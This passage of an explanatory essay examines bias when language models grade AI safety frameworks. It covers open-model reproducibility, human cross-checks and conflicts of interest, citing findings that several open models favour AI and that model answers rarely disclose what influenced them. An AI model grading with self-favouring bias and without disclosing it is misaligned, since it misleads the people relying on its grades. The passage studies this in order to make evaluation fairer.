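If the team uses an open model, which anyone can download and run, it can keep the same version for years, and a company that disputes its grade can repeat the test. This makes bias easier to find but doesn't remove it. Most leading open models also come from companies with their own claims to defend. Lehr and colleagues found self-preference in Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models, and seven of the 11 models that favoured AI in the salary and degree experiments were open.

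### Human checks and human conflicts

Human checks are the best protection against biases that models share, because they provide an outside standard. To check for a bias toward AI, a team can have people grade claims about AI and similar claims about other technology without seeing the model's grades. If the model gives higher grades than the people do only on the AI claims, the team can estimate the difference and correct for it. People can also be too enthusiastic about AI, so real results are a better standard where they exist.

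Human graders may also have conflicts of interest, as SaferAI did when it graded the G42 framework it had helped to write. Like models, human experts may recognise a well-known framework even when its name is removed.

Rules are easier to set for people's conflicts of interest than for a model's bias. A person can declare a past employer and let someone else grade that company, as a judge with a conflict would. SaferAI disclosed its work for G42, whereas the models' answers rarely included what had influenced them. One person's conflict also usually affects fewer grades than a model's bias, which can affect every document if a team uses the same model for everything.

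Bias is easier to measure in models than in people. A model can grade the same passage under six names in separate sessions, but a person would remember it. To test people, a team would have to show each version to a different group, which requires many more graders. Under a fair procedure, no grader, human or model, would score a company it has ties to, and the team would publish those ties with the results.
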